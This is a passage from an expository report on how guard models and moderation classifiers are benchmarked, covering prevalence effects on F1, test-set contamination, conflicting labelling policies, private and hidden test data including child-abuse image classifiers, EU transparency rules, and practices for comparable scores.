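Llama Guard 4 with its own policy had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts and 0.67 on moderated ones. Most of this difference comes from prevalence, the share of posts that are unsafe. The model caught 42% of the unsafe random posts and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, its F1 would be about 0.58 on a set that was 83% unsafe. The remaining 0.09 comes from the posts themselves, since its recall was higher on the moderated ones.

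Llama Guard's F1 of 0.67 is much worse than the 0.91 in the last row, which comes from flagging every moderated post regardless of content. The other models' scores of 0.91 and 0.92 are hardly evidence of skill either, since they barely differ from that baseline. On the moderated posts alone, Shieldstral and Gemini look equally good, but Shieldstral flagged 315 harmless random posts and Gemini flagged 13.

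Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9% for Shieldstral on text benchmarks. Harmful examples are far more common in those benchmarks than on Bluesky, so both that figure and the 0.13 can be correct.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that specialised safety models are ineffective for this kind of moderation. Their false-alarm figures support this conclusion, because they are based on 964 harmless posts. Their recall figures are weaker evidence, since each of the 24 unsafe posts changes recall by about four points. Meta designed Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, so the comparison tests whether it transfers to social media rather than how well it does its intended job.

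In the same study, adding detailed enforcement rules to the category names roughly halved the share of posts that the general models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used the published rules of Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. A test with Bluesky's own rules might give different scores.

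### Independent comparisons

Researchers who don't make guard models can remove some of these differences by running every model themselves. Bassani and Sanchez did so in 2024 with GuardBench, a collection of about 146,000 text examples, 59% of them unsafe. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe GuardBench as the first systematic evaluation of guard models, but note that it has no jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. According to *Poly-Guard* (2025), GuardBench also inherits the weaknesses of the datasets it merges.

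For a smaller, more controlled comparison, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) sampled about 200 examples from each of seven public sets, half harmful and half benign, and converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag". (One of the sets, ToxiChat, contains Reddit conversations from 2021 and is unrelated to ToxicChat.) Hu ran six general models and four guard models on all of the roughly 1,400 examples. To check the label mapping, he had two other language models relabel 150 examples under the original policies, and they agreed with his labels at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. He published every model's verdict on every example, so others can apply paired tests such as McNemar's without rerunning the models.

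Hu also calculates a weighted error for each model at different levels of prevalence. The weighted error is (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is prevalence and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table uses his false-alarm and miss rates with λ = 1.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at 50% prevalence | Cost at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
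| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| A program that never flags | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

OLMo misses more than half of the harmful examples and does poorly on Hu's balanced test, but it has the lowest error of the four models when only 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms count equally. The program that never flags anything has an even lower error, so a platform with little abuse has to count a miss as much worse than a false alarm. If a miss counts ten times as much, Qwen2.5-32B again does better than OLMo at 5% prevalence, with a weighted error of 0.22 against 0.36.

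All four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful examples and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu excluded a set of questions about everyday morality from this comparison because guard models are not meant to judge them.

He also tested calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. All six general models were overconfident. Dividing each model's internal scores by one fixed number, fitted on half of the examples, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction leaves the verdicts unchanged, so two models can have the same F1 and still need very different corrections before an operator can use their scores to decide which posts to send to a moderator.

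Hu's models are small and most date from 2024, so his results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The prompt format also affected the results. When he swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the dominant type of error reversed in 4 of 12 tests.

Omni-UBench is much larger, with 183,977 examples from 37 sources that include images, audio and video. Wang and colleagues score each model on safety (catching harmful requests), utility (passing ordinary ones) and reliability (not reacting to superficial cues). The overall score is the cube root of their product.

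| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B, a guard model | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, which the researchers trained further as a guard | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |

The two models' overall scores are almost identical, although one is 20 points better at catching harmful requests, so the overall score gives an operator almost no help in choosing between them. The researchers trained the Qwen model on other examples from the same collection, which probably helped it. Two general models without such training scored highest overall, MiMo-V2.5 with 91.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.6.

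### Do the rankings agree?

The choice of test set matters more when benchmarks rank models in different orders. *FlexGuard* compares seven guard-model configurations on several public sets. The table gives F1 for three of them. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial", and its strict setting counts those messages as unsafe.

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 |
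|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 63.8 | 68.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 81.3 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.6 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |

Llama Guard 3 ranks last of the seven on ToxicChat and third on OpenAI Moderation. The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model at different settings, and the better setting depends on how strictly the creators of each test set labelled borderline messages. A developer can raise the model's ToxicChat score by 17 points by changing the setting.

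*Omni-UBench* shows the same instability. Across its 15 models, the rank correlation between F1 scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation is about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. The further-trained Qwen model ranks first on ToxicChat and tenth on OpenAI Moderation.

Hu found a more stable ranking, in which leaving out any one of his seven benchmarks did not change the order of his ranked general models by macro F1. But those models were far apart, with scores from 44 to 82, and he averaged over the remaining six sets. Changing the test set therefore tends to preserve large differences between models but often not small ones. Singh and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard beats Nemotron 3.5 by 4 points on prompts from three public sets, a lead that another selection of sets could easily reverse.

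Moderation classifiers also seem to do better on test sets made by their own developers. According to *AEGIS* (2024), OpenAI's moderation service did better on OpenAI's test set than on ToxicChat or NVIDIA's Aegis data. One explanation is that a company's classifier and test set follow the same policy. Another is that the sets differ in difficulty. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) found that the service scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in one collection of chatbot conversations above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat.

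### Test examples in the training data

Public test sets can easily leak into training data by accident, because developers of guard models gather every labelled safety dataset they can find, and some of those are test sets. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers found that their training data contained 899 of the 900 examples in the test set PL-Guard, and 765 of the 900 in a harder version. They discarded both results. They also found 149 of the 1,000 examples from another Polish test set in their training data, so they tested on the other 851.

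They found the copies by comparing texts exactly, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization, a method that misses any copy with a changed word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes a looser check that looks for any run of eight words, or word pieces, that appears in both a training prompt and a test prompt. This check found overlaps between WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and safety tests.

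*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a similar audit of 464,092 training examples. The overlap was 21.3% for Aegis 2.0, 3.2% for ToxicChat and 0.42% for OpenAI Moderation. It was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a chatbot), but only 0.07% for an English translation of the same examples. A model that had learned the Russian versions might recognise the English ones, but a check that compares words cannot detect this kind of overlap.

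If a model has memorised the answers to the 21.3% of examples that overlap and gets 80% of the rest right, its accuracy would be 0.213 + 0.787 × 0.80 = 84.3%. The gain of about 4 points is as large as Qwen3Guard's lead over Nemotron 3.5. The real gain is probably smaller, because models do not memorise every training example.

Outsiders can't run these checks without the training data, but they can write new versions of the test questions and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause. However, the new prompts may have been harder, and the book on training language models cautions that contamination is difficult to prove this way.

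Developers face the same limit when they start from another company's model. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 on Google's Gemma 3 and can search the examples it added, but Google chose the text on which Gemma first trained. Hu reports results separately when training and test data are known to overlap, as they do for WildGuard and Aegis on the test sets that share their names.

### When a wrong answer follows a different rule

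A model can also lose points for correctly applying a policy that differs from the one used to label the test set. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of ToxicChat examples whose labels changed under another policy. In some, the chatbot's reply was empty. ToxicChat's annotators judged the user's message, which could be toxic, but a policy about replies treats an empty reply as safe. In others, a user attempted a jailbreak and the chatbot refused, which is unsafe if the policy covers attempts and safe if it covers only successful ones.

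The FlexGuard paper introduces FlexBench, a test set built to measure the effect of strictness alone. Annotators gave each of 4,000 prompts and replies one of five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict rule allows only benign items, the moderate rule also allows low severity, and the loose rule allows moderate severity too. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 75.2 under the moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each rule.

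They interpret Qwen3Guard's fall as brittleness, but the prevalence of unsafe examples also changes with the rule. Half the examples are benign and the other half are spread evenly over the four higher levels, so 50% are unsafe under the strict rule and 25% under the loose one. If a classifier with an F1 of 83 at 50% prevalence kept the same error rates, with a false-positive rate between 10% and 30%, it would score between about 65 and 75 at 25% prevalence. The change in prevalence could therefore explain most of Qwen3Guard's fall. FlexGuard fell less, from 84.0 to 78.3.

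Some F1 scores are the same as a program that flags everything would get at the same prevalence. Llama Guard 3 scores 66.7 on prompts under the strict rule, and WildGuard scores 66.7 on replies under the strict rule and 54.5 under the moderate one. The calibration apparently set thresholds so low that both models flagged every example in these cases.

Researchers deal with conflicting policies in different ways. Hu keeps each dataset's original labels and reports results for each one separately. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead uses several language models and human reviewers to relabel 32,460 examples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. The labels are then consistent, but scores on them no longer match earlier scores on the same examples. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares models only on whether content is safe or unsafe, because the datasets define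 their categories in incompatible ways. This avoids disagreements about which category a threat belongs to, but not about whether crude language is unsafe.

People can disagree about how to apply the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave two general models Bluesky's full policy and examined the moderated posts that the models labeled differently. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). When one model labeled a post "rude" and the other labeled it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision in 40% of cases. For such posts, a model's score against a single correct label depends as much on who chose the label as on the model.

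### The case for private tests

Given these problems, a company that runs a website or chatbot has good reasons to write its own private test. It can sample its own traffic, label it under its own rules and measure performance at the prevalence its moderators face. Keeping the examples private also prevents developers from training on them. Singh and colleagues advise users of Nemotron 3.5 to check it against their own policies and user populations. Bluesky, for example, could not have predicted from Shieldstral's 84.9% average that a third of its harmless posts would be flagged.

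This is a strong argument about choosing a product, but it does not justify using a private score to tell others that one model is better than another. In OpenAI's in-house test, each example comes with several policies, and a model gets credit only if its verdict is right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. OpenAI's report does not give the number of policies, so if errors were independent, a score of 46.3% could mean that the model was right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or about 93% of the time on each of ten. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they cannot run a rival model on the same examples. On ToxicChat, which outsiders can obtain, gpt-5-thinking scored higher, 81.0% against 79.3%.

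A private test can also be too small. If 2.4% of posts are unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample, a company would have to label about 16,500 random posts to find 400 unsafe ones. Many companies will label fewer, and their recall estimates may be too uncertain to show which of two good models is better.

A test can follow one platform's policy without being private. Majumdar and colleagues based theirs on Bluesky's rules and are releasing the labelled posts to researchers for non-commercial use. Companies that keep their examples private could still publish the policy text, the counts behind each score and the results of one freely available model on the same examples.

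## Testing on data that cannot be published

Unlike most private test data, a test set of child sexual abuse images cannot be published even in part, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries and each viewing harms the children again. Researchers can still measure classifiers on data they never see, and some of the methods would also work for hate speech.

Platforms look for abuse images with hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. Hash matching can't recognise a new image, so platforms also run classifiers that estimate how likely an upload is to show abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of these classifiers, all of them opaque.

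### OpenAI's model card

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier of abuse images. A model card describes how a model works and how it performed in tests. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for such a classifier. ROOST, a non-profit, has a stake in the release because it connected the classifier to its own free moderation software.

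OpenAI tested the classifier offline on stored images and online on real uploads. For the offline test, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US hotline for reporting abuse images, gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases. OpenAI used material from such cases for both training and testing, so the same image could have ended up in both sets, and the card has a section on removing duplicates. Overlap between different photographs is harder to rule out, since two of them may show the same child in the same room.

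OpenAI broke down the offline results by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as Black at 2.5 to 4 times the rate of the others. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance unless fewer than about 20 images were tagged as Black. According to ROOST, the classifier also did worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

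AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) explains that the online test used images people had uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

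These relative figures don't give the actual precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. The old tool's precision cannot have been much above 52%, because the new tool's would then have exceeded 100%. The figures also don't show how many abusive images both tools missed. To estimate that, trained reviewers would have to examine a random sample of unflagged uploads, and abuse images are so rare that the reviewers might look at many thousands of uploads without finding one.

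### Precision in live use

OpenAI explains in the card why precision on stored images can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. The precision formula given earlier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. The table applies these invented rates to a million images.

| Abuse images per million | Abuse images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
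|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 425,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 100 | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 17 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

A website in the last row would need people to review about 60 flagged images for each one that showed abuse.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists results from other settings, provided by companies that tried the classifier early. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

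The partners' results show that the classifier is useful outside ChatGPT, but readers can't use them to rank the three settings. fal measured precision at a high threshold, SafetyKit measured recall on one kind of image, and invideo AI's figure depends partly on the company's rules for banning people.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote on 24 November that the card advances child safety, because organisations need such figures to set thresholds and plan human review. They credit OpenAI with revealing the racial gap and expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST.

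The researchers interpret the gap cautiously. If the test set resembles real cases, images of Black children would be more likely to go undetected, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The researchers also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the tags may be a poor guide to which images are difficult for the classifier.

The more serious obstacle is that other developers publish no model cards, so customers can't tell whether a competitor's classifier has a smaller or larger gap. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal constraints and the difficulty of evaluation discourage any developer from publishing first. A customer who sees 61.3% might choose a worse product whose maker has published nothing. ROOST tries to counter this by having its software show a model card for every outside classifier it connects to, with empty fields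 if the developer has supplied no information.

Even if a competitor published a card, readers could not tell from the two cards which classifier is better, because each developer would probably test on different images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built with the UK's Child Abuse Image Database to perform differently from those built with American data. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of detection tools.

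Researchers tested Perspective by sending it labelled comments, but this method can't be used for abuse images. Under OpenAI's developer guide, only approved organisations may use the classifier, and developers must never submit known abuse images. A hotline that lawfully holds thousands of verified images therefore can't send them to the service and count how many it flags.

The name of OpenAI's child-safety classifier, "omni-moderation-csam-latest", does not identify a version, and neither does the name of its general moderation model. If OpenAI upgrades the classifier without revising the card, the published figures will be for a model that customers no longer use.

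### Sending the model to the data

Independent testers can avoid most of these obstacles by keeping the hidden examples in one place. Developers send in their software, and the testers run it on the examples and return the scores.

PAN, a long-running series of competitions on analysing the authorship and style of texts, tests software through a platform called TIRA. Participants submit their software instead of a file of predictions, and TIRA runs it without internet access so that it can't send out the test data. In 2021 PAN asked for software that could tell from 200 tweets whether an account spread hate speech. The winner averaged 79% accuracy over English and Spanish, with 100 test accounts in each language. A single account could change that average by half a percentage point, so small differences between entries meant little.

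The US standards agency NIST uses the same method on a much larger scale. It asks companies to submit face-recognition software and runs it on government photographs that never leave its control. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images. Many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, but a few showed almost no difference. Customers could therefore compare how much each supplier's error rates differed by race, which buyers of child-safety classifiers cannot do.

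Academic researchers and Brazil's Federal Police have built a small shared test set for detecting abuse images. It contains just over 2,000 images, more than 800 of which show abuse. The police keep the images and run researchers' programs on them, and the researchers receive only the overall results. In principle, any developer willing to hand over a program could have it tested on the same images as its competitors' programs.

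Hidden data can also change a ranking. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, entrants submitted code for detecting manipulated videos. The best score on the public test set was about 83%. The winning entry ranked only fourth on that set, and it scored about 65% on a hidden set that included ordinary videos from the internet.

The host has to pay for computers and staff, and larger models cost more to run. It also has to guard against software that leaks test data through its answers. Developers must trust the host with a valuable program, and a company that sells access only over the internet may refuse. Participants cannot read the examples their software got wrong, so they have trouble spotting bad labels. The public also has to trust the host's labels.

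### Synthetic examples and proxies

Researchers can also avoid sharing sensitive data by making new examples. People wrote the templates for HateCheck, but language models can now produce far more text than a team of writers. ToxiGen, released in 2022, contains about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, all generated by a language model. Human reviewers checked a sample and labelled 94.5% of the supposedly toxic statements in it as hate speech.

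Generated text exposes no real person's posts, and its creators can share it freely and include kinds of abuse that keyword searches miss. But a test built from it measures how well a classifier detects the kind of hate speech that one generator produces. And if 5.5% of the texts labeled toxic are not toxic, a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 94.5%.

Synthetic abuse images would not solve the legal problem. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it is illegal in the United States to test the safeguards of AI models with such material, even if it is simulated.

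Developers can instead test proxy systems. These classifiers combine a nudity detector with an estimate of the person's age, while others learn from real abuse images. Researchers can lawfully test the nudity detector on images of adults and the age estimator on ordinary photographs of children. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* raises the question of how well the age estimates in proxy systems work for different groups. NIST has tested age-estimation software on visa, border and police photographs, with developers submitting their programs as they do for its face-recognition tests.

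Detectors that score well separately may not score well in combination. If the nudity detector catches 95% of relevant images and the age estimator recognises 90% of children, together they catch about 86%, assuming their errors are unrelated. But the errors may be related, since a dark or badly framed photograph might defeat both detectors. An age estimator trained on faces also cannot work on an image that does not show one. Only a test on real abuse images would measure how often these failures happen.

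### Passwords, requests and platform datasets

Researchers have simpler options for material that is offensive but legal. They can publish an encrypted file with a password, which keeps casual readers and programs that gather training text from reading the examples, or they can ask each applicant to sign an agreement. The Allen Institute for AI requires users to accept its conditions before they download its WildGuardTest data.

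Neither password protection nor release on request gives the creators of a test set lasting control over it. A user can pass on the password or the decrypted file, and the creators can't recall a copy. Release on request also depends on someone answering. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) wrote to researchers who had promised in 1,792 biomedical papers to share data on request, and received data for about 7% of the papers. Researchers who study abusive language may be more helpful, but they also change jobs and lose files. A password or a signed form makes no difference for abuse images, because the recipient would still possess them.

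A platform can remove the uncertainty over republishing by releasing its own data. Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites, published its archive of about two million comments when it closed in 2017, and Jigsaw later paid people to label them. For Hateful Memes, Facebook avoided republishing users' images by rebuilding the memes with licensed photographs. It also added harmless versions of hateful memes in which only the picture or only the caption had changed, so a classifier had to consider the picture and caption together.

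The platform chooses what to release, however, and the substitutes may be easier than the originals. Kirk and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, tested them on memes from Pinterest, and found that real memes were more varied and included screenshots of conversations. Software also had to extract the captions from the real images, which introduced errors, whereas Facebook had supplied its captions as clean text.

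### Vetted access and data trusts

A platform that won't publish its data may let approved researchers use it. In a data trust, an independent organisation holds the data, or controls access to it, and decides who may use it under agreed rules. Everyone else depends on the approved researchers' reports, and a new team must apply before it can repeat the work, as with Jihadology's secure archive.

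Social Science One, which academics set up with Facebook in 2018, shows the risk of relying on a company to prepare the data that researchers use. Independent scholars reviewed research proposals, but Facebook alone prepared the data, which covered links that people had shared and included random noise to protect privacy. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published, and without that report the error could have gone unnoticed.

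Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right of access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, and show that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and allow the regulator to require researchers to work in a secure computing environment.

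The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against them. A study of how often moderation classifiers make mistakes seems to qualify, and the rules mention records of moderated content among the data researchers may request. Researchers must publish their results free of charge, but they can't publish the data. A vetted team could run several open classifiers on one platform's posts and release the error counts, but everyone else would still lack a common test set.

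Article 40 also requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that are already public. Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Published error rates

Article 15 of the Act also requires online services other than small businesses to publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

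The Act does not define accuracy or error rate, and the results depend heavily on the formula chosen. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are abusive. A classifier removes 8,000 of the abusive posts and 2,000 harmless ones. Then 1,000 people appeal the removal of their posts, and the platform restores 500 harmless posts.

| What the platform calls its error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
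| Share of harmless posts that the classifier removed | 2,000 / 990,000 | 0.2% |
| Share of all posts that it judged wrongly | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Share of removals that the platform reversed on appeal | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |

Meta has reported a figure of the third kind, which it calls the automation overturn rate. Such a rate depends on both how many people appeal and how good the classifier is. If a platform hides its appeal button, fewer users appeal and the rate falls. The rate also doesn't count abusive posts that the classifier missed.

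Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect data for these reports under common European templates, which standardise the categories and reporting periods. Platforms still apply different rules to different posts, and the prevalence of violations differs between them, so their error rates are not comparable even if they use the same formula. Comparing two languages on one platform is safer because the rules are the same, although users of one language may appeal more often.

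The EU also runs a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision and whether they used automation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms with the companies' own reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of them in X's data. The records leave out the posts, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were right.

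Vetted researchers could compare the precision of automated removals on two platforms by drawing a random sample from each and having the same people label both under one definition. With 1,600 removals from each platform and precision near 80%, each estimate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Estimating recall would take far more labelling, because the researchers would also need random samples of the posts that stayed up.

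## Practices that make scores comparable

A team can make its scores comparable with other teams' by following nine steps, listed here roughly in the order they come up. Experiments have measured the effects of some steps. The case for the others rests on arithmetic or on past mistakes they would have prevented.

### Step 1: Publish fixed test items with a version number and a checksum

The team puts the test posts in one file, with a permanent number, the text and the label for each post, and gives the file a version number. It also publishes a checksum, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the string, so a second team can confirm in seconds that it has the same posts. Madukwe and colleagues found four different sizes for the Davidson tweet dataset. With checksums, readers could have told which studies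 used the same examples.

A checksum for each post is even more useful. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test set of harmful add-ons for AI agents, publishes checksums so that others can verify its items and find duplicates. The owner of a private dataset could do the same, and outsiders could then check their training data for the hidden posts, though this would catch only exact copies. Checksums would also let anyone who had the text of a post confirm that it was in the set, which may matter to the person who wrote it.

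The file also needs to be stored somewhere stable. Madukwe and colleagues found that one hate speech dataset had disappeared from a researcher's personal page, and that the link to another led to a page without the data. They recommend institutional archives such as Dataverse, which could send a copy to anyone who applies from a verifiable email address.

### Step 2: Remove duplicates and split by author and date before any training

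A team should replace usernames and links with placeholders, remove duplicate posts, and then divide the data into training, validation and test sets before it learns embeddings or oversamples a rare class. It should do those last two steps only on the training set. Arango and colleagues re-ran two published classifiers, neither of which had been built in this order, and correcting the order lowered their macro F1 by 20 and 15 points.

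*Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found duplicates in 18 of 20 social media datasets. In Founta's tweet dataset, 8% of posts exactly repeated another post, and 13% did once placeholders had replaced usernames and links. Some copies of the same post had different labels, and the paper recommends dropping these unless someone relabels them.

Removing every post from the training data that was also in the test set lowered F1 from 84.2 to 83.4 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and from 85.9 to 85.7 on Founta's tweets, but raised it by two points on HatEval. The effect was much larger for some datasets of rumours, and in one of them F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9. For abusive language, removing duplicates seems to be an easy precaution that changes scores only slightly.

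Splitting by author changed scores by about seven points in GermEval and by far more on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of splitting by date. They sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then trained on the oldest 70% of each and tested on the newest 15%, so abusive posts made up the same share of both sets. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs, for a RoBERTa classifier on the English data and BERT classifiers on the rest.

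| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Sanguinetti, Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Jiang, Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Pereira, Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Founta, English | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods bring larger drops, but the Chinese dataset is an exception. They suggest it may have changed less because it covers only sexism. The large drop on Waseem and Hovy's tweets may also have another cause, since a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets and a split by date may separate those accounts.

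The later tweets do not seem to be inherently harder. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model they had not trained on either set, and it scored seven points higher on the later tweets than on the random sample. The trained classifier had probably learned topics and authors that were less common later.

A team that wants both kinds of split can choose a cut-off date and then delete every test post whose author also appears in the training set. This leaves fewer test posts and may make the score too pessimistic. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), which built deliberately difficult splits of hate speech data, cautions that random splits often overestimate performance in practice and that difficult ones probably underestimate it. Reporting scores on both a random split and a difficult one gives readers a range.

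### Step 3: Choose thresholds on validation data only

A team that picks the threshold with the best F1 on the test set gives its classifier an advantage, because no threshold chosen in advance can score higher there. The advantage is usually larger on small test sets, where moving the threshold past two or three posts noticeably changes the score. Google reported ShieldGemma's F1 at the best threshold for each test set, so those figures are the highest an operator could have achieved with the model on the same posts.

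The validation posts should come from the same author and date split as the rest of the data, and the team should publish both the threshold and the rule for choosing it. A rule such as "flag at most 1% of harmless posts" is useful because it does not depend on the prevalence of harmful posts.

Researchers who test a ready-made model and have no validation set can choose the threshold on one half of the labelled posts and test on the other half, much as Hu did when he corrected the confidence scores of language models.

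### Step 4: Report the full table of counts and a score at a stated prevalence

A team should report its counts of true and false positives and negatives, because readers can calculate almost any score from these four numbers. It should also state the prevalence of violating content in its test set and recalculate precision and F1 at one or two other prevalences, including one close to that of ordinary traffic.

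On Hu's balanced test, for example, gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless examples and caught 75.1% of harmful ones, while Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27.2% and caught 92.5%. Applying the prevalence formula to these rates gives the following F1 scores for the harmful class.

| Prevalence | gpt-4.1-mini | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

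The models look equal on the balanced test, but at 5% prevalence one scores twice as high as the other. Both would probably do better on a real website at the same prevalence, because Hu's harmless examples include many that benchmark creators wrote to look dangerous.

### Step 5: Test on several datasets and give every result

Yin and Zubiaga recommend testing hate speech classifiers on datasets they were not trained on, and *Lost in Moderation* repeats this advice. Cross-dataset experiments support it, since scores often fell by 20 points or more on another team's data.

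The team also needs to publish its label mapping, including which examples it left out. ToxiGen's statements have human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counts ratings of 4 and 5 as "flag" and ratings of 1 and 2 as "do not flag", and excludes statements rated 3. The excluded statements are the most ambiguous, so a team that kept them would probably report a lower score for the same model. Readers can allow for the difference only because Hu states the rule.

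An average over datasets can hide how well a classifier works on the kind of content an operator moderates. A classifier that scores 0.90 on news comments and 0.60 on tweets has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on both, but the first would perform much better on a news site.

### Step 6: Train several times and use a paired test

Training usually starts from random numbers, so the same code and data can produce different classifiers. Ren and colleagues' runs scored between 24.8 and 68.6 on the same test set. A team should decide in advance how many runs to do, perhaps five, and report all the scores, not just the best one.

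Small differences between scores can make rankings unreliable. Mu and colleagues saved five versions of each classifier, from the last five rounds of training, and ranked them with and without duplicates in the training data. The order changed in 17 of 19 datasets, which they interpret as evidence that duplicates undermine published rankings. But the five versions scored within 0.9 points of each other on HatEval, and training from another random start would probably have reordered them too.

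Repeated runs matter less for ready-made language models that always choose their most probable answer. The error rates of Hu's models had a standard deviation of at most 0.012 across three random seeds.

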